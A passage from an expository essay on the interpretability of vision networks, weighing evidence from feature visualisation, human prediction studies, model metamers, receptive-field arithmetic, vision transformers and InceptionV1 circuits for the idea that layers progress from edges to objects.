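The low scores near the input are not very damaging. Two photographs of cats may share few edges, so the scale has little to measure there, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good visualisation might differ from photographs in its low-level features. The middle layers matter more because they include layers that Olah and colleagues had described as responding to parts of objects, and a cat visualisation with proper ears and paws ought to activate the same units as real ones. The rise near the end is weaker evidence for the method than it may seem, since the program optimised these images for the last layer. Geirhos and colleagues also point out that similar activations in late layers can result from different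 paths through the earlier ones.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. Their experiment supports this for class pictures made from one network by the 2017 method. It does not test pictures of middle-layer texture units, which are made without using the layers above them. But it does undermine the common reading of the gallery's middle-layer textures and top-layer dog as successive stages in recognising a dog. When the dog picture passes through the network, its middle-layer activations resemble those for photographs of dogs no more closely than the activations for photographs of pizza do.

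### What a maximum leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues also prove that even a perfect visualisation would leave much of a unit's behaviour undetermined. They treat a unit as a function f from images to numbers between 0 and 1, and suppose that someone knows which images produce the highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are. They then ask how well this person can predict f(x) for another image x.

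Guessing the value halfway between the minimum and the maximum is wrong by at most half the range. According to the theorem, no method of prediction can guarantee a smaller error. For every function f and every rule for turning visualisations into predictions, there is another function f′ with the same extremes for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some image. This holds for functions that neural networks can compute, including networks trained in the usual way, and for functions that only increase as their inputs increase. For these functions, no method can even guarantee a correct answer to whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

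Two units can have the same visualisations but respond very differently to other inputs. Suppose each unit's input is a single pixel, and its activation is 0 for black and 1 for white. One unit's activation could stay close to 0 until the pixel is nearly white and then rise sharply, while another's could rise almost to 1 as soon as the pixel is slightly lighter than black. Both units have a white pixel as the visualisation of their maximum and a black pixel as that of their minimum, but for a mid-grey pixel the first is nearly off and the second nearly fully on. If we knew that the activation was a linear function of the pixel's brightness, the two extremes would determine every value in between. With two or more pixels, the extremes are not enough to predict the values in between, even for a linear function.

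This is a worst-case result about guarantees. The units of trained networks may be easier to predict from visualisations than the functions in the proof, and a person who makes such predictions may do better than chance. The result doesn't apply to someone who also knows the weights or has seen how the unit responds to thousands of photographs. Experiments are needed to measure how useful the pictures are in practice.

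### Predicting activations from pictures

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first such experiment on units in the middle of a network. On each trial, a participant saw nine images that activate an InceptionV1 unit very strongly and nine that activate it very weakly. The participant had to choose which of two new photographs, one from each extreme, activates the unit strongly. The 18 reference images were made with the 2017 optimisation method in some trials and were ImageNet photographs in others.

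With optimised images as references, the ten participants were right 82% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and participants without any reference images did little better than that, so optimised images do contain information about how units respond to photographs. But with photographs as references, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a baseline, accuracy was 92% and correct answers came 3.7 seconds faster on average. In a second experiment with 23 people, when participants saw only one strongly activating image, accuracy was 73% with a photograph and about 65% with an optimised image. Experts did no better than lay people, and units hand-picked for their clear optimised images were not significantly easier than randomly chosen ones.

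Photographs may have an unfair advantage because the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues fairly reply that the aim is to explain how units behave on natural images, and that advocates of optimisation had claimed it would capture a unit's preferences more precisely. A greater weakness for testing the hierarchy is that the task is too easy to show which level a unit belongs to. If the choice is between a terrier and an empty sky, someone who thinks the unit detects dog faces and someone who thinks it detects fur will both choose the terrier.

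Olah and colleagues had argued that optimisation separates what causes a unit's response from what merely accompanies the cause in photographs. If so, people who have seen the optimised images should be able to predict how covering part of a photograph affects the unit's response. In the follow-up, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) came closer to testing this. They took photographs that strongly activate a unit and made two copies of each, covering a different part of each copy with a square of 90 by 90 pixels. One square lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

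The experiment had 50 online participants in each of five conditions. Those who saw optimised images were right 67% of the time. Those who saw photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch scored 66% to 67%. Those who saw no reference images scored 60%. Always choosing the copy whose main object is less covered, which requires no knowledge of the unit, would score about 63%. The two lead researchers also took the test and did only slightly better than the online participants.

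Optimised images therefore had no detectable advantage on the task where they should have had one. Pictures of any kind improved people's accuracy by only a few percentage points over guessing from the photograph alone. Results varied widely between units, and people predicted a few easily but many hardly better than chance. A large cover, like Zeiler and Fergus's grey square, hides a dog's eye and the surrounding fur together, so even a perfect score would not have shown which of the two the unit depended on.

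Fel and colleagues used a similar task with 174 participants to compare MACO with the 2017 method, for class units in VGG-16, a ResNet and a vision transformer. People who saw MACO's pictures did significantly better than those who saw the older ones, while the older pictures gave no significant difference from seeing no pictures at all. This is good evidence that better regularisers help. The study did not test photographs, so it doesn't show whether MACO's pictures help people as much as photographs do.

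Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the first task on a much larger scale, with 767 units from nine networks and more than 130,000 responses. Accuracy with photographs was about 80%, and it was higher than with optimised images in every network where they compared the two. They left out optimised images for vision transformers because there was no accepted way to make them. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. In most networks, the depth of a layer was only weakly related to how easy its units were to interpret, so there is no general pattern of units becoming harder or easier to interpret in later layers.

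In a further test on two networks, they made the task slightly harder by taking the photographs to choose between from around the 99th and 1st percentiles of the unit's activations, instead of the very ends of its range. The better photograph still activated the unit more than about 99 in 100 others would. Accuracy fell almost to chance when the references were optimised images, and it also fell steeply when they were photographs. I think this is the most serious result of the series for the gallery, because a network has to classify every photograph, and nearly all photographs fall below the 99th percentile for any given unit.

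Because asking people is expensive, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the participants with a program in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. The program measures how similar two images look and picks the test photograph that better matches the references. Its scores had a correlation of 0.98 with the human scores for whole networks and 0.80 for single units, which is about as high as the noise in the human data allows. They also used it to predict which untested units in two networks would be easiest and hardest to interpret, and 236 new participants confirmed the predictions. Across 835 networks and more than 70 million units, networks that classify more accurately tended to have units that are harder to interpret. These scores use photographs as references, so they are not evidence in favour of optimised images. They do suggest caution in extending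 conclusions from InceptionV1's relatively clear units to later, more accurate networks.

### Model metamers

The methods above maximise one response. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, instead tried to reproduce all of a layer's responses at once. They passed a photograph through a network and recorded the activations at one layer. Then they started from a noise image and changed its pixels to bring its activations at that layer as close as possible to the recorded ones. The result is called a model metamer, after the term in colour vision for physically different lights that look the same to people.

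In a network where information flows only forward, two images with the same activations at one layer also have the same activations at every later layer, and therefore the same classification. Their activations at earlier layers can differ. Feather and colleagues accepted a metamer only if its activations matched the photograph's far better than two random photographs match each other, and if the network gave the metamer and the photograph the same label.

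They then showed people metamers from ten image classifiers and asked them to assign each one to one of 16 categories. People often recognised metamers of early layers, but recognition fell with depth. Many metamers of the latest layers looked like noise, and people categorised them at close to chance, although the networks classified them as accurately as the original photographs. Running the optimisation in other ways changed their appearance somewhat, but people still could not recognise them.

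This casts some doubt on the idea that late layers represent whole objects in roughly the way people do. A metamer of a dog photograph activates a supposed dog detector in a late layer, and every other unit in that layer, almost exactly as much as the photograph does, but people see no dog in it. A visible outline or face is therefore not necessary to produce the layer's response to the dog. Outlines may still play a part when the network processes photographs. The search for a metamer starts from noise and has no regulariser, so it is likely to end among the same strange images that unregularised feature visualisation produces.

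Two later studies support this. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirmed that late-layer metamers of single networks are unrecognisable, but found that images matching the late layers of several networks at once can look natural. This fits Feather and colleagues' finding that people tend to recognise the metamers that other networks also recognise, which suggests that much of the strangeness is specific to each network. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searched without gradients for images that change a chosen layer's activations as much as possible while one later unit keeps responding as before. When the chosen layer was late in an ordinary network, other classifiers recognised these images far more often than metamers of that layer. Evidently, both recognisable and unrecognisable images can preserve a late response, and which kind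 a search finds depends on what it holds fixed and how it proceeds.

A network's training also affects how easy its optimised images are to interpret. In adversarial training, the program slightly alters each training image in whatever way most misleads the network, and the network has to learn the correct label regardless. According to *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), which reviews the work of Feather and colleagues, this improved the recognition of metamers more than any other change they tried, including training on images with altered textures. However, late-layer metamers remained much harder to recognise than photographs in every network. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found similarly that feature visualisation's optimised images were significantly more helpful for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than for the ordinary one, but still far less helpful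 than photographs. Because adversarial training changes a network's weights, clear pictures from such a network are evidence about that network only.

### Pictures as hypotheses

Defenders of feature visualisation can reply that much of this criticism is aimed at a claim they never made. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and they checked their own pictures against photographs. In one example, the picture for a unit in the middle of InceptionV1 seems to show the top of a dog's head, with eyes and a curved outline. They added a term to the objective that favours differences between the pictures in a set. Some of the new pictures had no eyes, and one had edges that curved the other way, so they revised their guess to fur texture. The photographs that activate the unit broadly supported this, including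 one of a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur.

Here the method worked as its defenders say it should. Researchers formed a hypothesis from one picture, then corrected it using more pictures and some photographs. *Inceptionism* describes a similar case, in which optimised images of dumbbells included a muscular arm. Mordvintsev and colleagues suspected that the network had perhaps never been trained on a dumbbell without one. Photographs of dumbbells lying on a floor would be enough to test this.

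Geirhos and colleagues similarly recommend using visualisations to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it, and always combining them with other methods, including natural examples. The human experiments give only modest support for this combination. In the occlusion task, participants who saw five photographs and four optimised images did no better than those who saw only one kind. The most strongly activating photographs also show only the top of the unit's range, and a set of nine will not always include an image like the spoon, which was informative because it broke the usual link between fur and dogs.

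The reply defends the method convincingly, but it doesn't justify the conclusion that people have drawn from the gallery. The 2017 layer labels describe what the pictures look like. On a second look, the dog's head, which had seemed to be part of an object, turned out to be a texture, and no similar check has been published for most of the units in the gallery.

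## How much of the progression follows from growing receptive fields

A unit in the first layer of Zeiler and Fergus's network receives a 7-by-7-pixel square from a photograph 224 pixels wide. If a dog fills the photograph, the square contains a few hairs, part of a line or a single colour. No set of weights could make this unit detect the dog, so part of the progression in the published pictures would appear in any convolutional network, whatever it had learned. Vision transformers help to show how large that part is because even their first layer can use the whole image. Untrained convolutional networks also help because their receptive fields grow with depth although they have learned nothing.

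### Calculating the size of a receptive field

The filters in layer 1 move across the image two pixels at a time, a step that papers call the stride. Neighbouring numbers in a layer 1 map therefore come from squares that lie two pixels apart, and a pooling step that combines three neighbours in a row covers 7 + 2 + 2 = 11 pixels. The general rule is

new field = old field + (filter width − 1) × product of earlier strides

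The calculation starts from a single pixel. Pooling counts as a filter, because it also combines neighbouring positions.

| Step | Filter width | Stride | Calculation | Field (pixels) | Zeiler and Fergus's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 7 | 2 | 1 + 6 × 1 | 7 | |
| Pooling | 3 | 2 | 7 + 2 × 2 | 11 | |
| Layer 2 | 5 | 2 | 11 + 4 × 4 | 27 | corners, edges with colours |
| Pooling | 3 | 2 | 27 + 2 × 8 | 43 | |
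| Layer 3 | 3 | 1 | 43 + 2 × 16 | 75 | textures, text |
| Layer 4 | 3 | 1 | 75 + 2 × 16 | 107 | dog faces, birds' legs |
| Layer 5 | 3 | 1 | 107 + 2 × 16 | 139 | entire objects |

These limits restrict the size in pixels of what a unit can detect, not the kind of thing it detects. A distant dog could fit into the 27 pixels of layer 2, but most dogs in ImageNet photographs are much larger. Even in layer 5, a unit at one position covers a square with a little under 40% of the photograph's area, so it can respond to an entire keyboard only if the keyboard fits into that square. Only the fully connected layers receive input from the whole photograph.

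### Influence within the field

Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured a pixel's influence on a unit by how much the unit's response changes when the pixel changes slightly. Pixels near the centre of the receptive field have more influence than those near the edge because more routes lead from them to the unit. In a stack of three layers with filters three positions wide, the seven pixels in a row have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 routes to the unit.

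With many layers, these counts approach a bell curve. For n layers of filters with width k, stride 1 and equal weights, its standard deviation is

σ = √(n(k² − 1) / 12)

Filters three positions wide give a nominal field of 21 pixels after 10 layers and 81 after 40, but σ only doubles, from 2.6 to 5.2 pixels. Luo and colleagues call the region with non-negligible influence the effective receptive field. (The term is ambiguous: *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) uses it for the whole region that can affect a unit.)

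The proof covers simplified networks without rectifiers, but random networks with rectifiers behaved similarly in experiments. Luo and colleagues also examined a network trained to label the parts of street scenes. Training widened the effective field of its top-layer units from about 100 pixels across to about 150, still far below their nominal field of 505 pixels.

By the same reasoning, about 95% of the influence on a unit in Zeiler and Fergus's layer 5 falls within 97 of the 139 pixels along each direction, if weights are equal and pooling is treated as averaging. This estimate is rough because trained weights are not equal. It also describes the effect of small changes to pixels, and a particular unit may depend heavily on a contour near the border of its field. Still, it makes the phrase "entire objects" look doubtful for anything that fills much of the photograph.

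### What field size leaves open

The largest pattern a layer can detect grows with depth, because no unit can respond to a pattern larger than its receptive field. But deeper layers can still detect small patterns. Suppose a layer 4 filter has a weight of 1 at its centre for one layer 3 map and 0 everywhere else. It copies that map unchanged, since activations are never negative. A network could carry an edge detector up to layer 5 in this way, and Zeiler and Fergus's grass unit is a texture detector in layer 5.

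Field size also doesn't determine which pattern a unit detects. A 7-by-7-pixel square can contain a checkerboard, a dot or random speckle as well as an edge, and a 139-by-139-pixel square can contain a dog or only fur.

Receptive fields stay the same size during training, so Zeiler and Fergus's pictures from different stages help separate the effect of learned weights from that of field size. The lower layers settled within a few passes through the training data, while the upper layers developed only after 40 to 50 of the 70 passes. The recognisable patterns in the upper layers therefore depended on learned weights as well as on large fields.

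Edges do not have to come first either. In the all-convolutional network of Springenberg and colleagues, the first layer has filters 11 pixels wide with a stride of 4. The second has filters of width 1, which mix the maps at each position without combining neighbouring positions. The third has filters of width 3. By the rule above, the three layers' receptive fields are 11, 11 and 19 pixels wide. Gabor filters, small striped patterns that respond to an edge or line at a particular angle, appear only in the third layer.

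Filter size cannot explain the delay. Zeiler and Fergus's first layer has edge filters only 7 pixels wide, and AlexNet learned edge filters in a first layer with the same filter width and stride as Springenberg and colleagues' network. Springenberg and colleagues do not explain the delay. Perhaps the layer of width-1 filters meant the first layer did not need finished edge detectors, since later layers could assemble them from simpler pieces.

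The structure common to photographs is a likelier explanation than the training labels for why edges are so common in early layers. *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (2024) compared the weights of trained networks directly and found much the same spatial patterns in the filters across datasets, layer depths and filter sizes. The same patterns emerged when the training labels were random, so a network apparently doesn't need to learn about dogs or keyboards to acquire them. The labels did affect how VGG-type networks combined maps, which differed between networks trained on true labels and those trained on random ones.

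### Vision transformers

A vision transformer divides a photograph into patches, for example 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and represents each patch by a list of numbers. In every layer, an operation called attention adds to each patch's list a weighted average of information from all the patches, near and far. The network computes the weights separately for each photograph. A small feed-forward network then processes each list separately. At the end, the network computes the class scores from an additional list, the class token, which belongs to no patch.

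In these networks, the nominal receptive field is the whole image from the first layer on. If growing receptive fields were the only cause of the progression, they should not show it.

In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) measured the distance between each patch and the patches it took information from. Each attention layer has several parts, called heads, that compute separate weights. In the lowest layers, some heads used mainly nearby patches and others drew on the whole image. In the highest layers, all heads took information over long distances.

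Networks trained on JFT-300M, Google's collection of about 300 million photographs, showed this pattern. Large transformers trained only on ImageNet, which is much smaller, did not learn to use nearby patches in their lower layers, and they classified much less accurately. So training can produce a tendency to begin with local information even when the architecture does not impose it. The lower accuracy of the ImageNet-only transformers suggests that this tendency is useful, but the smaller training set could have reduced their accuracy in other ways.

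The order is also looser in vision transformers than in convolutional networks. Raghu and colleagues compared layers by how similarly they represent the same images. Low and high layers differed clearly in a ResNet but were much more alike in a vision transformer. The lower half of the ResNet's layers corresponded to roughly the lowest quarter of the transformer's.

Much of this similarity comes from skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output and so carry information from early layers to later ones. When Raghu and colleagues trained transformers without the skip connections in one block, the layers before that block no longer resembled those after it. They also found that effective receptive fields were larger in the transformer's low layers than in the ResNet's. The transformer's receptive fields became much more global about halfway up, although each patch's own pixels still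 had a strong influence.

Similarity between layers doesn't show what the layers respond to. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) made optimised images for units in the feed-forward parts of 38 vision transformers. They describe a progression from edges and textures to parts and then objects, much as in convolutional networks. They also paired the images with photographs. The optimised image for one layer 5 unit looked like gravel, and in a photograph of a lizard on a gravel road, the unit was active on the gravel but not on the lizard.

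Ghiasi and colleagues found such local activation in every layer except the last, which surprised them, since any patch could have influenced any other. The last layer spread the information across the image. The network classified 84.2% of photographs correctly when it used the class token, as it normally does, and an average of 75.75% when it used the list for a single patch instead. But a unit that is active in only one part of the image can still depend on information from elsewhere. It could be active only on a dog's patches because attention had already supplied them with information about the rest of the dog.

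Ghiasi and colleagues' evidence for the progression has the same weaknesses as other evidence from optimised images. They judged the stages by eye, used regularisers that favour smooth images, and got readable pictures only from the feed-forward units. Pictures of the quantities the network uses to compute attention were mostly noise and could not be used to tell early layers from deep ones.

*Vision Transformer Visualization* (Nguyen, Vuong and colleagues, 2022) reports, to the contrary, that even the level 0 embeddings carry "rich semantic details", unlike in convolutional networks. But information can be present in a layer without any unit that responds to it specifically, just as all the information about a dog in a photo is present in the pixels.

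### Newer evidence from vision transformers

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) gives more systematic evidence for a progression. The study used sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features from a large learned set. The researchers labelled about 6600 of these features by hand, 200 from each layer of three transformers. The transformers were an ordinary classifier, CLIP (trained to match photographs with captions) and DINOv2 (trained without labels). In all three, the features generally moved from colours and lines in early layers to objects in late ones.

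Many of the earliest features were confined to single patches. One first-layer feature detects L-shaped corners but misses them when they are split between patches. Attention could have joined the pieces, but each patch's representation starts with only that patch's pixels. The division into patches therefore works somewhat like a small receptive field, so vision transformers are an imperfect test of whether the progression follows from growing receptive fields.

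The second layer of the classifier already had curve detectors tuned to different angles, which together covered all angles. A feature in a later layer responded to the foreheads of various animals. The middle layers were the hardest to interpret. Some of their features responded to the gap between two objects or to vanishing points, which are not textures, patterns or parts. Hand labelling is subjective, but 16 non-specialists agreed with the researchers that in every layer the autoencoder's features were easier to interpret than the network's own units.

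Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, measured how layers group images, without labelling features. They took 900 images with high, medium or low edge density, colour warmth or texture complexity, and found each image's ten nearest neighbours in a layer (the images with the most similar activations). By chance, about 15.2% of the neighbours would share the image's category. In early layers, over 48% did in every network they tested.

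In two classifiers, a vision transformer and the convolutional network ConvNeXt, this share fell in later layers. Neighbouring images instead increasingly showed objects that people had given similar names. DINOv2's late layers also grouped images by what they showed, but they kept the low-level information as well.

The exception was iGPT, a transformer trained to predict the next pixel of an image. All its layers grouped images mainly by low-level properties. Grouping by meaning was weak throughout and peaked in the middle layers. Mahaut and Baroni suggest that the training task explains the difference, because nearby pixels are more useful for predicting the next pixel than knowing what the object is. The networks also differ in size and other respects, and the test of meaning used only 50 images, but iGPT is a good counterexample to the idea that depth alone produces a progression from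 edges to objects.

The progression can also continue beyond objects. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found 90 features at layer 36 of a 40-layer DINOv2, each covering a complete group of related classes, such as whales, woodwind instruments or warships. Few features were active in the early layers, so this method reveals little about how the progression begins.

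Later layers aren't better for every task, though. *DINOv3* (2025), a report on a transformer with 7 billion weights, attached a simple classifier to each layer and found that accuracy rose smoothly with depth. But estimating distances, tracking objects and matching points in three dimensions worked best around layer 32, slightly better than at the final layer. If the last layers represented objects as increasingly complete spatial arrangements, we might expect these geometric tasks to keep improving until the end.

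The layer in which a transformer detects a feature can change during training. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the class token at many layers and stages of training, and tracked features by comparing which images activated them. Features moved mostly early in training, and more often towards earlier layers than towards deeper ones. In a convolutional network, a feature that needs 139 pixels could not move down to a layer with a 27-pixel field. Järve and colleagues also found that deeper layers stabilised sooner than shallow ones, the reverse of what Zeiler and Fergus saw. The two studies used very different measures, so the contrast may not be due to the architecture.

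### Untrained networks

An untrained convolutional network has the same receptive fields as a trained one, so it shows what field growth does without learning. Deconvnet pictures don't help much here, because they can reproduce much of the input photograph even when the weights are random. Researchers have instead measured which images activate the units and how much a simple classifier can learn from each layer's activations.

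Some results seem to show that object detectors can arise without training. In *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, Song, Baek and colleagues (2020) randomly shuffled AlexNet's weights and showed the network faces and 15 other classes of images. Some units in the last convolutional layer responded selectively to faces. In a fuller study, *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) found such units in randomly initialised networks and reported that they allowed an untrained network to detect faces.

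If this holds for other objects, a late unit that prefers a class of object is weak evidence that training produced an object detector. But selectivity is easy to overestimate. *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) looked for units that respond to a particular number of items in an image. It found that 12.8% of units in an untrained network did so, compared with 9.6% in a trained one, but the share in the untrained network depended on how many images the test used. With too few images, even random units showed response curves like those of neurons in monkeys. The study did not test faces, so it does not refute the finding about face units, but it is a reason to treat that finding with caution.

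Untrained networks look less impressive when classifiers are attached to their different layers. *Challenging the Classical View* trained such classifiers to name facial expressions from two camera angles and tested them on a third. On four successive stages of an untrained network, their accuracy was 16.5%, 16.2%, 15.5% and 16.5%, close to chance at every stage. Accuracy for naming the person was 7.9%, 7.1%, 13.6% and 6.1%. Neither accuracy rose steadily, so the growing receptive field did not bring more useful information about the faces.

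Comparisons with the brain suggest that representing texture requires training too. *Correspondence of Deep Neural Networks and the Brain for Visual Textures* (2018) tried to use the activations of a network's second layer to predict how V2, an early visual area, responds to textures. Random weights gave a worse fit than trained ones, and adding more random layers did not make up the difference.

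Training may matter less in layers nearer the input. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compared small networks with human brain scans. In V1, the first visual area of the cortex, an untrained network matched the scans as well as a conventionally trained one when both received images at the training resolution of 32 pixels (correlations of 0.045 and 0.046). The untrained network matched better at 224 pixels, but only because of the mismatch with the training resolution. In LOC, an area that responds to objects, the trained network matched better. The V1 correlations are tiny, and nobody has yet repeated the comparison with a large ImageNet network, but the results fit the idea that architecture explains more of the early stages than of the later ones.

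## Whether later layers assemble the features of earlier ones

The order of the layers does not show whether a unit for circles uses a unit for curves in the layer before it. The circle unit might rely on other units in that earlier layer instead. Google Research's 2017 account, in which edges lead to textures and textures to patterns, therefore needs evidence about the connections between units.

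### What evidence of assembly looks like

The most direct evidence is the weights. In an invented example, a filter covers two positions, one above the other, and receives input from a window unit and a wheel unit. Each of these units outputs 1 where it detects its object and 0 elsewhere. Two later units could combine these outputs as follows.

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight for a window at the top | 1 | 1 |
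| Weight for a window at the bottom | 0 | 1 |
| Weight for a wheel at the top | 0 | 1 |
| Weight for a wheel at the bottom | 1 | 1 |
| Constant b | −1 | −1 |
| Response to a window above a wheel | 1 | 1 |
| Response to a wheel above a window | 0 | 1 |

Unit A responds only when the parts are arranged as they are in a car, while unit B responds to either arrangement. Only unit A assembles a car in the sense the usual account implies, although pictures of the two units could look much the same.

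A large weight has no effect if the earlier unit it connects from is inactive. Researchers therefore multiply each weight by that unit's activation on a particular image to see how much the unit contributed to the later unit's response. Someone who understands the weights should also be able to predict the response to a new image. They can then intervene, for example by setting an earlier unit to zero, and check whether the later response changes as expected. Researchers call a group of units and the weights between them a circuit if together they compute something identifiable.

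### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

The strongest evidence that later layers assemble the features of earlier ones comes from ten units in mixed3b, the second module of InceptionV1. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) first checked that each unit detects curves at its own orientation.

They studied one of the ten units especially closely because some of the work had to be done by hand. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing a clearly different way and images without a curve, without seeing how strongly the unit had responded to them. Almost all of the strongest responses were to curves, but the unit responds weakly far more often than strongly. When the researchers weighted the responses by how often each activation level occurs, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the unit's total activation. They attribute the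 rest to noise and labelling errors, since visualising which earlier units had contributed revealed faint curves in many of the other images. They may well be right, but their explanation is hard to refute because it relies on curves found after the labelling.

The tuning curves come from rotating photographs that excite one of the ten curve detectors. The unit's response followed a bell curve centred on its preferred orientation, and as it fell, the response of the unit tuned to the next orientation rose. The ten units cover most orientations but leave two large gaps, which are partly filled by units that respond to two orientations at once. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) later used sparse autoencoders to find more curve detectors that fill gaps of this kind.

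Cammarata and colleagues also drew their own curves, because photographs are not labelled with the radius of the curves in them. Simple drawings raised the units' activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above average, and changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. Corners also activated the units, more strongly the more the corners were rounded into an arc. One weakness was that barely perceptible changes to a curve could shift the response by several standard deviations.

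*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) uses the weights to show how a network builds its curve detectors. A curve detector gets its main input from simpler curve detectors and line detectors in the previous module. The weights from a simple curve detector to a full one of the same orientation form a 5 by 5 grid in which the positive weights lie along a curve. The full detector therefore responds when the simple one is active at each point along an arc. The weights from simple detectors for the opposite orientation are negative along the same arc. Across detectors for different orientations, the pattern of weights rotates with the orientation.

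These grids are slightly simplified. The connection passes through an intermediate step with its own rectifier, which the published weights leave out. Olah and colleagues also do not understand the role of many smaller weights. Building curve detectors from the simple description is a good test of whether it is enough.

In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues built curve detectors out of simpler features. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, one of them set about 50,000 weights without looking at those of the original network. The design combines the small striped filters of the first layers into rough lines, then into lines and simple curves, and finally into curve detectors. At each step, the positive weights follow the tangent of the shape that the next unit detects. This many weights is manageable because most units are rotated copies of others,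 which Shah estimates reduces the amount to understand by a factor of about 50.

The hand-written units' activations on drawn curves approximate those of the original units across a range of radii and orientations. Shah notes that the hand-written units work less well with varied colours and textures. They therefore reproduce the basic response to curves, but not everything the trained units use to detect curves in photographs. The comparison is also between activations, so it does not measure how well InceptionV1 would classify images using the hand-written units.

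Even so, this is convincing evidence that a network can assemble a shape from smaller pieces in the right places. But the sequence runs from edges to lines to curves, with no texture step. It fits LeCun and colleagues' description, in which edges form particular arrangements, much better than Google's, in which edges form textures. Curve detectors are also only a few layers from the input, so this evidence doesn't show whether the network assembles whole objects in the same way.

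### Dog heads and cars

*Zoom In* describes two further circuits that extend into later layers. One spans four layers and detects dog heads. It has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads, and each pathway has negative weights into the other. Later units combine the two and respond to a head facing either way. The position of the parts also matters. For example, a unit for a head with a neck responds to the head only on the correct side of the neck.

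This surprised Olah and colleagues, because the network could have learned a much simpler unit that adds up eyes, fur and snouts wherever they occur. They mention that more direct routes to the later head units bypass the left and right pathways, so the circuit is only part of what drives these units. The same group reported that removing the unit for right-facing heads with necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. This supports the circuit better than the weights alone, because it shows an effect on the network's output.

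The other circuit leads to a car detector in mixed4c, roughly in the middle of the network. The detector receives input from units for windows, car bodies and wheels. Windows excite it at the top of its filter and wheels at the bottom. It would be a unit A in the invented example above. This is close to the textbook picture of parts forming an object, although in the next layer the car feature seems to spread over several units that mostly detect dogs.

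It is hard to say how typical these circuits are. *Zoom In* presents three, and Olah and colleagues say that they chose examples they considered illustrative. They report that thousands of hours of studying units convinced them that most units, or in some cases combinations of units, are understandable, but this is an informed judgement rather than a count. A random sample of units, including the failures, would give a much better estimate of how often the network assembles objects this way. The work involved explains why they did not take one, since the study of the ten curve units was meant to last a week and took months.

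They also call their evidence that other networks learn the same features "anecdotal". They found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG-19 and a ResNet as well as InceptionV1, but had not shown that the same pattern of weights produces the detectors in each network.

### Removing layers and training again

If every layer were a necessary stage of assembly, removing one should seriously harm the network's performance. Zeiler and Fergus tested this by removing some of the eight layers in their copy of AlexNet and training the smaller network from scratch. They measured the top-5 error, the share of photographs for which the correct class is not among the network's five highest-scoring classes.

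| Layers removed | Top-5 error |
|---|---|
| None | 18.1% |
| 7 | 18.4% |
| 3 and 4 | 22.1% |
| 6 and 7 | 22.4% |
| 3, 4, 6 and 7 | 50.1% |

In Zeiler and Fergus's pictures of their own network, layers 3 and 4 show textures, dog faces and birds' legs. Removing these two layers from a slightly different network raises its error rate by only four percentage points. Removing the two fully connected layers has a similarly small effect, even though they contain most of the weights. The network does dramatically worse only when all four layers are removed, and Zeiler and Fergus concluded that overall depth matters more than any particular section.

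Each network was retrained, so the remaining layers could learn to perform the functions of the missing ones. The results are therefore compatible with later layers assembling the features of earlier ones, but they make it unlikely that textures, parts and objects each need a separate layer.

Zeiler and Fergus also attached a simple classifier to each layer of their trained network and tested it on Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 256 categories. Accuracy rose from 24.6% with layer 1 to 46.0% with layer 3, 65.6% with layer 5 and 71.7% with layer 7. Later layers therefore contain more usable information about objects, but this increase does not show how the network combines its features. Accuracy would also rise if later layers merely gathered more evidence of fur and grass from larger regions of the image.

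### Deleting layers from a trained residual network

A harsher test is to delete a layer after training, without retraining the network. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, did this to two kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. One was a 15-layer version of VGG, in which each layer receives only the previous layer's output. Deleting any single layer reduced its accuracy to chance.

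The difficulty of removing a layer does not prove that every stage is necessary, because a layer that only reordered its input maps would be just as hard to remove. Without it, the next layer would receive the maps in the wrong order.

The other was a residual network, or ResNet, with 110 layers. Its layers form 54 blocks, each with a skip connection around it:

yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁ + fᵢ(yᵢ₋₁)

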